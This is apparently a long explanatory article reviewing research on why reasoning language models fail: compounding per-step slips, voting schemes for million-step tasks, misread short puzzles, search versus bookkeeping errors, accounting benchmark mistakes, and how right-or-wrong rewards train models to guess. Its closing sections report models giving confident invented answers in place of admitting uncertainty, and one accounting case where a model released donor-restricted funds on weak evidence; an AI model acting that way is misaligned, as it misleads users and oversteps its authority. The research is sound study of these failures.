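A slip is a single wrong step in a procedure that a model otherwise follows correctly. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a slip, it completes a task of $s$ steps with probability $p^s$. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi (255 moves) in 77% of attempts and the ten-disk version (1,023 moves) in 36%. With 99% accuracy per step, it would solve eight disks in 8% of attempts and ten disks about once in 29,000.

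Even a constant slip rate can therefore produce a collapse like the one Apple's researchers reported. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the whole puzzle falls from 73% with five disks to 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine.

A model that slips on 1% of steps can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At a slip rate of 0.1%, it can complete a task of about 693 steps half the time. Cutting the slip rate to a tenth therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, although its accuracy on single steps rises only from 99% to 99.9%. Short tasks also give RLVR little signal for making that improvement.

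### Noise that builds up with length

In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli report that $p^s$ fits real models poorly, and they derive a replacement from how these models process text. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. When a model adds two long numbers, each step needs only one digit from each number and the carry, so the other digits should have no influence. Raju and Netrapalli propose that the model still gives those digits a little attention, and that the resulting errors build up as the text gets longer.

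Let $c$ be the length of the task, such as the number of digits or moves. The leaked attention shifts the model's internal result away from the correct one. The derivation takes the largest shift in a run and splits it into $q$ components, roughly one for each wrong token that could plausibly replace the right one. It assumes that each component $E_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0. If the errors from different tokens tend to push in the same direction, their total grows in proportion to $c$, so the variance is $\sigma^2c^2$. The model outputs a wrong token when the shift is longer than some threshold $\tau$. The accuracy is then

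$$a = P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{q}E_i^2<\tau^2\Big) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{q/(2rc^2)} t^{\,q/2-1}e^{-t}\,dt, \qquad r=\frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

where $\Gamma(q/2)$ is the same integral taken to infinity. Only two numbers have to come from data. They are $r$, which measures the noise relative to the threshold, and $q$.

With $q = 2$, the formula reduces to

$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table compares this, for $r$ = 0.0001, with independent slips at a constant rate of 0.46%, which gives the same accuracy at a length of 100:

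| Length | Noise formula | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks because the model has to settle on a definite token at each step, which wipes out any shift below the threshold. It then drops faster than independent slips would predict. At very large lengths the decline slows again, and accuracy becomes proportional to $c^{-q}$, so with $q = 2$ doubling the length divides it by four. (The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, but its appendix and a direct expansion of the formula both give $c^{-q}$.)

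Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing lists, adding and multiplying long numbers, and applying a chain of simple formulas. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle and supplied a rule that determines every move. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fitted values imply an accuracy of 98% at 63 moves, 52% at 127 and 11% at 255, which are the lengths of the six-, seven- and eight-disk solutions. Models from 2025 stopped solving the ordinary puzzle at close to these lengths.

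The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where the pattern of errors was erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula.

The good fit is weaker evidence about what causes the errors. If errors from different tokens were unrelated, the variance would grow in proportion to $c$ instead of $c^2$, and a formula based on that assumption fits the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer $c^2$ because it gives values of $q$ that are easier to interpret. They measured only the models' answers, so their tests don't show directly that leaked attention causes the errors.

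If attention leaks because the digits look alike, labelling them should help. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, so that 7,869 became $7x^3+8x^2+6x+9$ and every digit had its own label. The fitted length at which half the answers are correct rose from about 8 digits to about 17. With this prompt, Flash did better than the larger Pro model did with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also spelled out more steps and told the model to check its conversions carefully, which may account for some of the gain.

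### A slip rate that rises with depth

Another way to correct $p^s$ is to let the slip rate grow during the task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, write the chance of a slip at step $d$ as

$$\epsilon(d)=\epsilon_0+g\,d$$

so that the chance of completing $d$ steps without an error is at most about

$$\exp\left(-\epsilon_0 d-\frac{g\,d^2}{2}\right)$$

For GPT-4o they estimate $\epsilon_0$ = 0.02 and $g$ = 0.001, so the slip rate doubles from 2% to 4% over the first 20 steps. The formula's predicted accuracy falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with 35 steps if the slip rate had stayed at 2%. At 30 steps the predicted accuracy is 35%, and the measured accuracy was 34%.

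In Guo and colleagues' main test, the model has to rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items. For example, turning 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 takes three swaps. The lists had 8, 12 or 16 items, and the hardest needed 60 swaps. Guo and colleagues call the number of swaps at which accuracy falls to 50% the "deterministic horizon". Across twelve models, it ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini, with GPT-4o at 22 and o3 at 29.

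These thresholds are probably too low for current models. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The reasoning models ran at medium or default effort, and no model could write more than 8,192 tokens, not counting hidden reasoning. Problems that needed more swaps also tended to have longer lists, so the number of steps wasn't the only thing that changed. But other tasks in the study kept the amount of information fixed and gave similar thresholds.

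Guo and colleagues attribute the rising slip rate to attention spreading out as the text grows. They express $g$ as a decay rate of 0.15 divided by a length of 150 steps, but they assumed both values, and the data determine only their ratio. Attention did spread out in the models they could inspect, but they calculate that this accounts for only about 11% of the rise.

They also argue that the limit comes from the architecture and that training can't remove it. Their evidence is that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy on problems deeper than 20 swaps by only 0.9 points. But the study fine-tuned only this one small model and didn't try reinforcement learning. o3-mini has the highest threshold, followed by o3 and DeepSeek-R1. All three are reasoning models, which suggests that training for reasoning may help, though the models differ in many other ways.

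The threshold also depends on the task. DeepSeek-R1's was 29 swaps here, and Raju and Netrapalli's fitted values for it are about 19 digits for addition, 37 moves for the Tower of Hanoi and 72 items for reversing a list.

### When one mistake leads to another

A model's earlier text is part of its input, so a wrong line can make the next line more likely to be wrong. Researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and according to *LEAD*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) attribute failures on long tasks to it. Guo and colleagues also found that errors tend to follow errors, but this could happen without self-conditioning if difficult steps tend to come one after another.

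In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé avoid this problem by testing GPT-5.2 on the hardest step of a Checker Jumping puzzle with 15 checkers on each side, and varying where the model starts. It got that step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two or three steps earlier. The step was the same each time, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Having just written correct steps seems to make the next one easier.

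GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model, so reasoning training has not stopped models from being influenced by what they have just written, at least at the low effort setting used here. By contrast, von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models nearly always recovered from wrong steps inserted into their mathematics. The format may explain the difference, since a required list of moves and positions leaves much less room to question and redo a step than free-form reasoning does. RLVR should encourage such repairs, because an attempt that fixes its mistake is more likely to pass than one that builds on it. But none of these studies compared the same model before and after RLVR.

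### Very short problems that fail

Models can slip even on very short problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested models on every problem up to a given size. A model's zero-error horizon is the largest size up to which it makes no mistakes. When asked whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, GPT-5.2 was right on all 30 strings of up to four digits but answered "odd" for 11000, so its horizon was 4. In multiplication, its horizon was 126. It got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82.

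In these tests, the model had no tools, always produced its most likely token, and saw one fixed prompt per task. For multiplication, the prompt told it to answer with only the integer. A model that has to answer at once can't write down a running count or a subtotal, so these results are weak evidence of how it performs with written reasoning. In OpenAI's web interface, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 also often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced, but Sato gives no error rate for these informal trials.

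GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may well handle these examples. But a model that gets 11000 right could still fail on another short string, which is why the method tests every case. The measure is also sensitive to small changes. Rewording the prompt moved Qwen2.5-14B's multiplication horizon between 26 and 43. Two larger Qwen models both had 98.6% accuracy on products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

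The wrong answers suggest that larger models follow a method but slip while carrying it out. For the largest Qwen model, 90% of wrong products differed from the right one by a multiple of ten, up to 100, compared with 58% for the smallest. One wrong answer for 34 × 29 was 1,006 instead of 986. A person who forgot a carry could make the same kind of mistake. GPT-5.2's answer for 127 × 82 is also off by exactly 100.

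Because the models always chose their most likely token, a model that failed a problem once would normally fail it every time. An average slip rate can therefore hide a few cases that almost always go wrong, and these cases matter a great deal in long tasks.

### Isolated steps and voting

If errors build up with length, one remedy is to keep each piece of work short. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request for every move. Each request gives the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. In this format, the slip rate did not noticeably rise as the team added disks.

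A million steps would still be hopeless at a slip rate of 0.1%, so MAKER also takes a vote on each one. It samples answers until one of them has $k$ more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

$$P = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

and the whole task succeeds with probability $P^s$. At 99.9% per step, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. On shorter tasks a small lead is enough. At 99% per step, requiring a lead of two votes would raise success on eight disks from 8% to 97%.

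The lead in votes needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain affordable. This requires splitting the task finely. If each request covered many moves, two answers would count as votes for the same result only if every move matched, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per request.

Voting also requires different samples to make different mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues found that when a model's reasoning becomes confused, it often writes a long answer or breaks the required format. About 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. MAKER therefore discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and samples again. This mainly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

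The system completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error when each chosen move had to lead by three votes. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The team chose it partly for its low cost, and its slip rate on single moves was comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models. Nearly all the moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

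### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting increases the error rate at a step where the most likely answer is wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 40%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of winning to 23%. One such step makes most runs fail, however reliable the other steps are.

Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checker Jumping. They isolated each move and supplied the strategy, much as MAKER does. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 almost never failed on most steps, but on larger puzzles each got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time. With 12 checkers on each side (168 moves), o4-mini never solved the puzzle without voting and solved it in 16% of runs with voting. Success rates didn't fall steadily as the puzzles got longer. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers on each side (195 moves) but 96% of those with 16 (288 moves).

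Most of these errors happened while the model was copying the board. It chose a legal move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when it wrote out the new position. Typically, o4-mini left out a red checker and GPT-5.2 added a blue one. The next request showed only the faulty board, so the model could not restore the correct position. *LEAD* calls this a "no-recovery bottleneck".

In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which may be why isolated steps worked so well there. Numbering the checkers might help, just as labelling digits seemed to help with multiplication, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this. They found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, so a vote among several models might also avoid some of these failures.

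Their own method, also called LEAD, gives the model some context when a step looks doubtful. It first samples several answers for the isolated step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The software discards any continuation that contradicts a move already made, then settles the doubtful step by a vote among the rest. This uses the effect seen in GPT-5.2, where a step that often failed at the start of an answer succeeded after a few correct ones.

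With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of the puzzles with 12 checkers on each side and 76% of those with 13. GPT-5.2 solved all of those with 13 to 16 checkers and 80% of those with 17. For 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per puzzle with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting. That is 36,000 tokens per move with LEAD. The method can miss an error when all the first samples give the same wrong answer. For the 17-checker puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 samples per step to make this rare.

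Errors can build up more over a long text, but handling each step in isolation removes earlier information that the model may need to avoid or correct a mistake.

### Running code

For tasks with exact rules, the model can avoid this trade-off by writing a program, because a computer carries out the thousandth step as reliably as the first. The model can still make mistakes when it writes the program, enters the data or reports the result, but more steps don't necessarily create more chances for these mistakes.

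Guo and colleagues measured the benefit by giving models a ready-made program that finds the shortest sequence of swaps. On problems deeper than 20 swaps, the twelve models solved 17% to 42% without the program and 76% to 94% with it. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in formatting the request or copying the answer. These mistakes still became somewhat more common on longer problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy with the program fell from 94% to 82%. The results with the program are close to a best case, since it was exact and already written.

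Sato points out that a model may also do a small multiplication itself and get it wrong, even when a calculator is available. And if the model has misread the problem, the program will accurately compute the answer to a different question.

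## Mistakes in short problems: misreading, lost search and poor judgement

Reasoning models also fail on problems that are too short for small errors to build up. They misread simple questions, lose their way while searching for a solution, or find the right facts and draw the wrong conclusion from them. RLVR doesn't seem to introduce the first two kinds of mistake, because models trained without it make them too, usually more often. It is less clear how much RLVR reduces them, since most studies test only finished models.

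### A question about Alice's brother

Suppose a girl called Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, however many brothers she has. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, wrote four versions of this question with different small numbers and tested each one 60 times on GPT-4.

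GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Telling it to think carefully and double-check its work didn't remove the difference.

Trouble with arithmetic or family words can't explain these failures. The team also described the same kind of family and asked for the total number of girls, which is again M + 1. Models that had almost always failed the original question did well on this one. They could add Alice to her sisters, but didn't reliably do so when answering the original question. On versions with low accuracy, the most common answer was wrong, so taking a vote among attempts wouldn't have helped.

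Nezhurina and colleagues describe the versions as differing only in their numbers, but some also mention the sisters before the brothers. GPT-4 failed a version with the sisters first and solved one with the brothers first, so the order may explain part of the gap. Neither change should affect a model that has understood the question. The team reports similar results for a harder problem about circles of colleagues, where the versions differ in a single number.

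### How reasoning models did

The original question had been public since May 2024, so the team tested reasoning models on newer variants. In one of them, Alice has 3 male friends and 6 female friends, all of these people are friends with each other, and none of them has other friends. The model must work out how many female friends one of Alice's male friends has, which is again 7. The table compares average accuracy on this problem with accuracy on MATH-500:

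| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1 was well ahead of DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek used both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, so the improvement can't all be credited to RLVR. The best model in the table, s1.1-32B, had learned from a small set of reasoning examples, with no reinforcement learning for reasoning of its own.

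Accuracy still varied widely between versions of the friends problem, about as much in models trained with reinforcement learning as in models that had only imitated examples. Training for reasoning therefore seems to make this kind of misreading less common without stopping irrelevant changes from affecting accuracy, and there is no sign that RLVR does better than imitation.

The 0.3% in the last row may partly reflect the test settings, because Nezhurina and colleagues ran all models at a temperature of 0.1. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the same model solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems at a temperature of 0 and 70% to 80% at 0.7. However, Nezhurina and colleagues also tried other settings and report that the main pattern didn't change.

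### Learning one version of a problem

A model can learn a familiar problem and still fail when its conditions change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the Alice question became public, answered nearly every version of it correctly, including versions with Bob in place of Alice. Its accuracy fell sharply on a problem with both of them, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has 3 sisters, Bob has 6 brothers, and the model must work out how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, Bob's 6 brothers plus Bob himself.

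Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original question had entered the model's training data. To test whether this could produce the pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question. Its accuracy on most versions rose from almost zero to almost 100%, and it also learned to handle the version with Bob alone, but it still did poorly on the problem with both Alice and Bob. This shows that training on one form of a problem can give a high score without much understanding of a closely related one, though it doesn't prove what happened to Claude.

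Nezhurina and colleagues note that models such as GPT-4o coped well when Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) varied the numbers and names in a standard set of grade-school problems. Alice problems may be harder because the answer must include a person who isn't counted in the given numbers.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across three of the newer problems, and their scores varied little between versions of a problem, though the team couldn't rule out that the models had seen similar problems in training. Both models are now old, and it's unclear whether the newest ones still fail on such questions. The writer Ethan Mollick, who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness of its abilities was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one experienced user's impression, and a user who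 asks each question once wouldn't notice if changing the numbers led to a different result.

### Answers that go off course

Some wrong answers begin with a sensible approach and then stop making progress. Kim and colleagues gave standard Qwen models 600 mathematics problems and sampled eight answers to each. They used GPT-5 to check the wrong answers for five signs of collapse: repetition, returning to the same dead end, drifting to a different problem, incoherence, and building on invented facts.

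In the five models with full counts, 54% to 62% of the wrong answers had collapsed in one of these ways. The team calls the pattern silent divergence, because each step can look reasonable and no contradiction prompts the model to go back. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but the share that involved a collapse stayed about the same.

None of the five was a reasoning model, and three were Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained. The 54% to 62% range therefore can't serve as an estimate for models trained with RLVR. But it shows that answers go wrong in this way without RLVR, so RLVR can't be the only cause.

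One of the problems was from the 2024 AIME. It concerns all rectangular boxes with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23, and asks for the radius $r$ of the smallest sphere that can contain each of them. A box with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$ just fits in a sphere whose diameter equals the box's diagonal, so

$$4r^2 = a^2+b^2+c^2$$

Because the sphere has to be big enough for every box, the solver needs the largest possible value of $a^2+b^2+c^2$. Qwen3-8B-Base looked for the smallest. It first tried a cube, and found that the volume would be 27 instead of 23. It then turned to a standard identity for the sum of the squares. Since the surface area is 54, the identity amounts to

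$$a^2+b^2+c^2=(a+b+c)^2-54$$

The model wrote that $a+b+c$ was unknown and that another approach was needed, then wrote the same identity again. It was still repeating this at step 245. The box that determines the answer measures 2 × 2 × 5.75, which gives $r^2 = 657/64$.

A single early misreading caused the loop. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on 800 examples of reasoning with frequent expressions of doubt, also began by looking for the smallest value, but it later expressed doubt about that approach and reached the right answer.

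### Too little doubt and too much

Researchers often use "underthinking" to mean giving up a promising approach too soon, and "overthinking" to mean continuing to reason or check after the work is right. The answer about the boxes shows a related fault, in which the model never checks the goal it set at the start.

Kim and colleagues counted answers in which a model started on a wrong path but corrected itself and reached the right result. Standard models did this in fewer than 1% of their answers, at most 44 per model, while four reasoning models did it in 622 to 755 answers each. Most of these corrections followed a visible problem, such as a contradiction or an impossible value, but 22% to 35% of those in the reasoning models began with doubt alone.

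Such doubt can help a model correct an answer that is going wrong. The team cut off wrong answers from two Qwen3 base models at different points, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. Around 15% of the wrong answers then ended correctly. When the team cut answers off 90% of the way through and let the model continue without the phrase, almost none did.

Kim and colleagues inserted doubt only into answers they already knew were wrong, where it could do no harm. Their result therefore doesn't contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made a base model less accurate. Someone using a model doesn't know which answers are wrong.

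The opposite experiment made models worse. The team fine-tuned a model on 800 of its own correct answers, written under an instruction to show no uncertainty. After this training, the score of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, or from 24 correct answers to 13.

Much of the doubt is misplaced, though. In a sample of 320 answers from the four reasoning models, only about a quarter of the doubts with no visible trigger came when the reasoning was wrong. The rest interrupted reasoning that was correct so far. This takes extra time and can lead the model to abandon a correct answer, although the study didn't measure how often that happened.

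RLVR can increase self-checking, as DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero showed, but so can other kinds of training. Two of the four reasoning models in this study had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and fine-tuning on 800 examples was enough to make some base models check their work. RLVR therefore probably reduces failures like the one with the boxes and adds some needless checking, but Kim and colleagues didn't compare the same model before and after RLVR. They also didn't measure how often models abandon an approach that would have worked, so the study provides little evidence about underthinking.

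### Searching and keeping track

Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, tested newer models on problems that separate bad search from bad bookkeeping. They used Petri nets, which engineers use to model software, communication protocols and factories. A Petri net has places that hold tokens (counters, unrelated to the tokens of a language model) and transitions that move them. When transition $t$ fires, the number of tokens at place $p$ changes from $M(p)$ to

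$$M'(p)=M(p)-W(p,t)+W(t,p)$$

where $W(p,t)$ is the number of tokens that the transition takes from the place and $W(t,p)$ is the number it adds. A transition can fire only if every place has enough tokens.

Suppose place A holds three tokens, and the task is to get two tokens into place C in as few firings as possible. Transition 1 turns one A token into two B tokens, transition 2 turns two B tokens into one C token, and transition 3 turns two A tokens into one C token. The best solution fires each transition once, for a total of three. A model that overlooked transition 3 would make a search error and need four firings. A model that failed to account for the two tokens transition 3 uses up would make a bookkeeping error, firing it twice and answering two.

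The benchmark has 4,800 questions at three levels of difficulty. Some ask for the fewest firings, as here. Others ask how many different states the net can reach, whether it can get stuck, or whether the number of tokens can grow without limit. Guessing would score about 25%. On the hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium reasoning effort, 59.8% at high effort and 77.8% at the highest setting.

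The team selected 2,960 failures from 36 combinations of model and effort setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled each one by its earliest mistake. As reasoning effort rose, the number of bookkeeping errors in the sample stayed about the same, but there were fewer errors in searching, generalising, and counting or comparing results. More reasoning seems to help a model consider more possibilities, but to help it less in following each one accurately.

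The sample can't show whether bookkeeping errors stayed equally common overall, because the team took up to three failures from each combination of model, task, difficulty and answer type, however many failures there were. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on hard questions fell from 69% at medium effort to 22% at the highest, so its bookkeeping errors may also have become rarer, though by less than its other errors. A model also assigned the labels, and people couldn't check all of them.

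The wrong answers support part of the classification. When models got the fewest firings wrong, their answer was typically too low. Missing a shorter route can only make the answer too high, so a model that answers too low must have allowed a forbidden move or miscounted. Consistent with this, most mistakes on this task were labelled as bookkeeping errors.

How the question presents the net also affects accuracy. The standard format is a compact list of connections. A more explicit format made the prompts almost four times as long, but raised the average accuracy of four models on hard questions from 29.9% to 36.5%. Misreading a terse description therefore accounts for some of the errors, and prompt length does not explain why these questions are hard.

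Longer answers were not generally more accurate once the team controlled for differences between models and questions, except on the task of finding the fewest firings. On the other tasks, a long answer may contain a thorough search or come from a model that is stuck.

With internal reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 54.3% to 25.7% on a sample of the questions, about the level of guessing, even though the prompt asked it to work step by step. It sometimes wrote as much as before, but it stated intermediate counts without working them out. The model's ability to search therefore depends on its reasoning mode. But the effort setting only affects how a trained model runs, so these results don't show whether RLVR reduces search errors, or whether it leaves bookkeeping errors unchanged.

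### Choosing the wrong basis in accounts

Professional work can involve many files and actions, but failure often comes from one bad decision. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. A typical task requires finding and reading about seven files. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and about 14 grading criteria for each, and another model checked each final answer against those criteria.

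Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average. No model fully solved more than 21.5% of the tasks within eight attempts, or more than 2.6% on every attempt. The developers selected sets of tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly, so the absolute scores are a poor measure of performance on ordinary bookkeeping, and the kinds of mistakes are more informative.

In one task, the model had to compare a law firm's list of client cost advances with its general ledger and check that the firm had classified all costs properly. Client cost advances are certain costs that the firm pays for a client and expects to get back, so it should record them as an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 found that both balances were zero and concluded that they agreed. It spotted a labelling mistake involving $2,950 but missed $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers that the firm had recorded as its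 own expense.

The model found the lawyers' bills but didn't open the document that gave the firm the right to recover the fees. It then took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed changing, although two zero balances will agree even when the costs that belong there are somewhere else. It met 11 of the 24 criteria.

Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures of the three best models, again using a language model to assign the labels. Most were reasoning failures, which made up 59% of the failures for Muse Spark 1.1, 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 79% for Claude Fable 5. None came from misuse of a tool. The two largest groups were reasoning failures that didn't involve calculation (22 cases) and errors in handling data (16 cases), which together account for 51% of the failures. In another seven cases, the model worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted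 it.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor, and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol had to base a calculation on a fixed number of hotel room-nights, but subtracted the rooms that were out of order. The arithmetic that follows such a decision can be flawless, so more careful calculation wouldn't correct the result. On a task about a new tenant, both models reported the floor area of one lease as the company's total.

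A larger budget helped only up to a point. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with $50, because $1 often wasn't enough for it to finish. But three models did slightly worse with no token limit than with a limit of 5 million. Benchek and colleagues suggest that this was a form of overthinking, in which the models kept exploring after they had found their best answer.

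They expect training on accounting to help more than better software around the model. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model to test it. All nine models were already trained, so the study can't show whether RLVR caused these errors, made them less common or had no effect on them.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results as it would judge a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on average.

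The next round, in November, covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 65%, although the two are roughly level on the group's index of general capability. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own draft may not reveal the problem.

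A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model could do 65% of the job, because someone still has to find and fix what the model got wrong, and that can take much of the skill needed to do the work itself. The tests are also specific to one small research organisation and reflect its idea of good work.

Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually cover easily graded tasks and that developers sometimes train models for them. RLVR also favours work that a program can check. Training has therefore plausibly improved judgement less than mathematics, but these tests can't confirm this because they compare finished models.

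### Training a model to revise its conclusions

The evidence is better for one formal kind of judgement, because researchers have tested a model before and after RLVR. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) studied defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. For example, a signature is a good reason to think a contract is valid. An expert's finding that the signature is forged defeats that conclusion, and proof that the expert examined the wrong document restores it.

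The team wrote such disputes in a formal language that lets a program work out which claims stand. The model is given twelve kinds of task, such as finding where the support for a claim fails, predicting which claims will change after an update, or adding something that makes a defeated claim acceptable again. For the last of these examples, the program applies the model's change and checks the result, so it can accept any solution that works.

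Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on these tasks with GRPO. The share of new problems that it solved completely rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, and it also improved on types and levels of problem that it hadn't seen in training. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which the model had to change the dispute to reach a given outcome. It improved on only some of the thirteen other benchmarks.

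RLVR therefore reduced this kind of error considerably, at least in a small model. But the problem included every argument and every rule for settling conflicts, and a program could compute the consequences. In the accounting cases, the model first had to recognise that a director's report is not a donor's permission, and the files contained no formal rule for making that distinction.

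## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, training favors guessing over "I don't know", because a guess is sometimes right and a wrong one scores no worse. Models trained this way tend to attempt more questions, including some that have no answer. The remaining errors are much harder to catch when they look like correct answers than when they come with a warning.

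### What a guess is worth

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even a random date would be right about once in 365 attempts, so on such a test it would score higher on average than abstaining.

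GRPO turns this into a training signal. Suppose a model guesses in four of eight attempts, abstains in the other four, and gets one guess right. The correct guess has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts have −0.38 each. The advantages add up to +1.51 for the guesses and −1.51 for the abstentions, so the group favours guessing even though three of the four guesses were wrong. If all four guesses are wrong, every attempt earns 0 and the group has no effect, so no result favours abstaining.

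Benchmarks also give developers an incentive to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this is why made-up answers persist through later training.

False answers begin in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Learning to reason removes some other false answers. When asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

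### Refusals before and after training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training has this effect. They used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition problems, then gave them questions with no answer. In the prompt, they told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

Many of these questions were competition problems with something missing. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are on a blackboard, someone erases one of them, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Song and colleagues removed the condition that the numbers start with 1. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That is correct if the numbers are 27 to 44, but 7 is correct if they are 1 to 69, so the altered question has no single answer.

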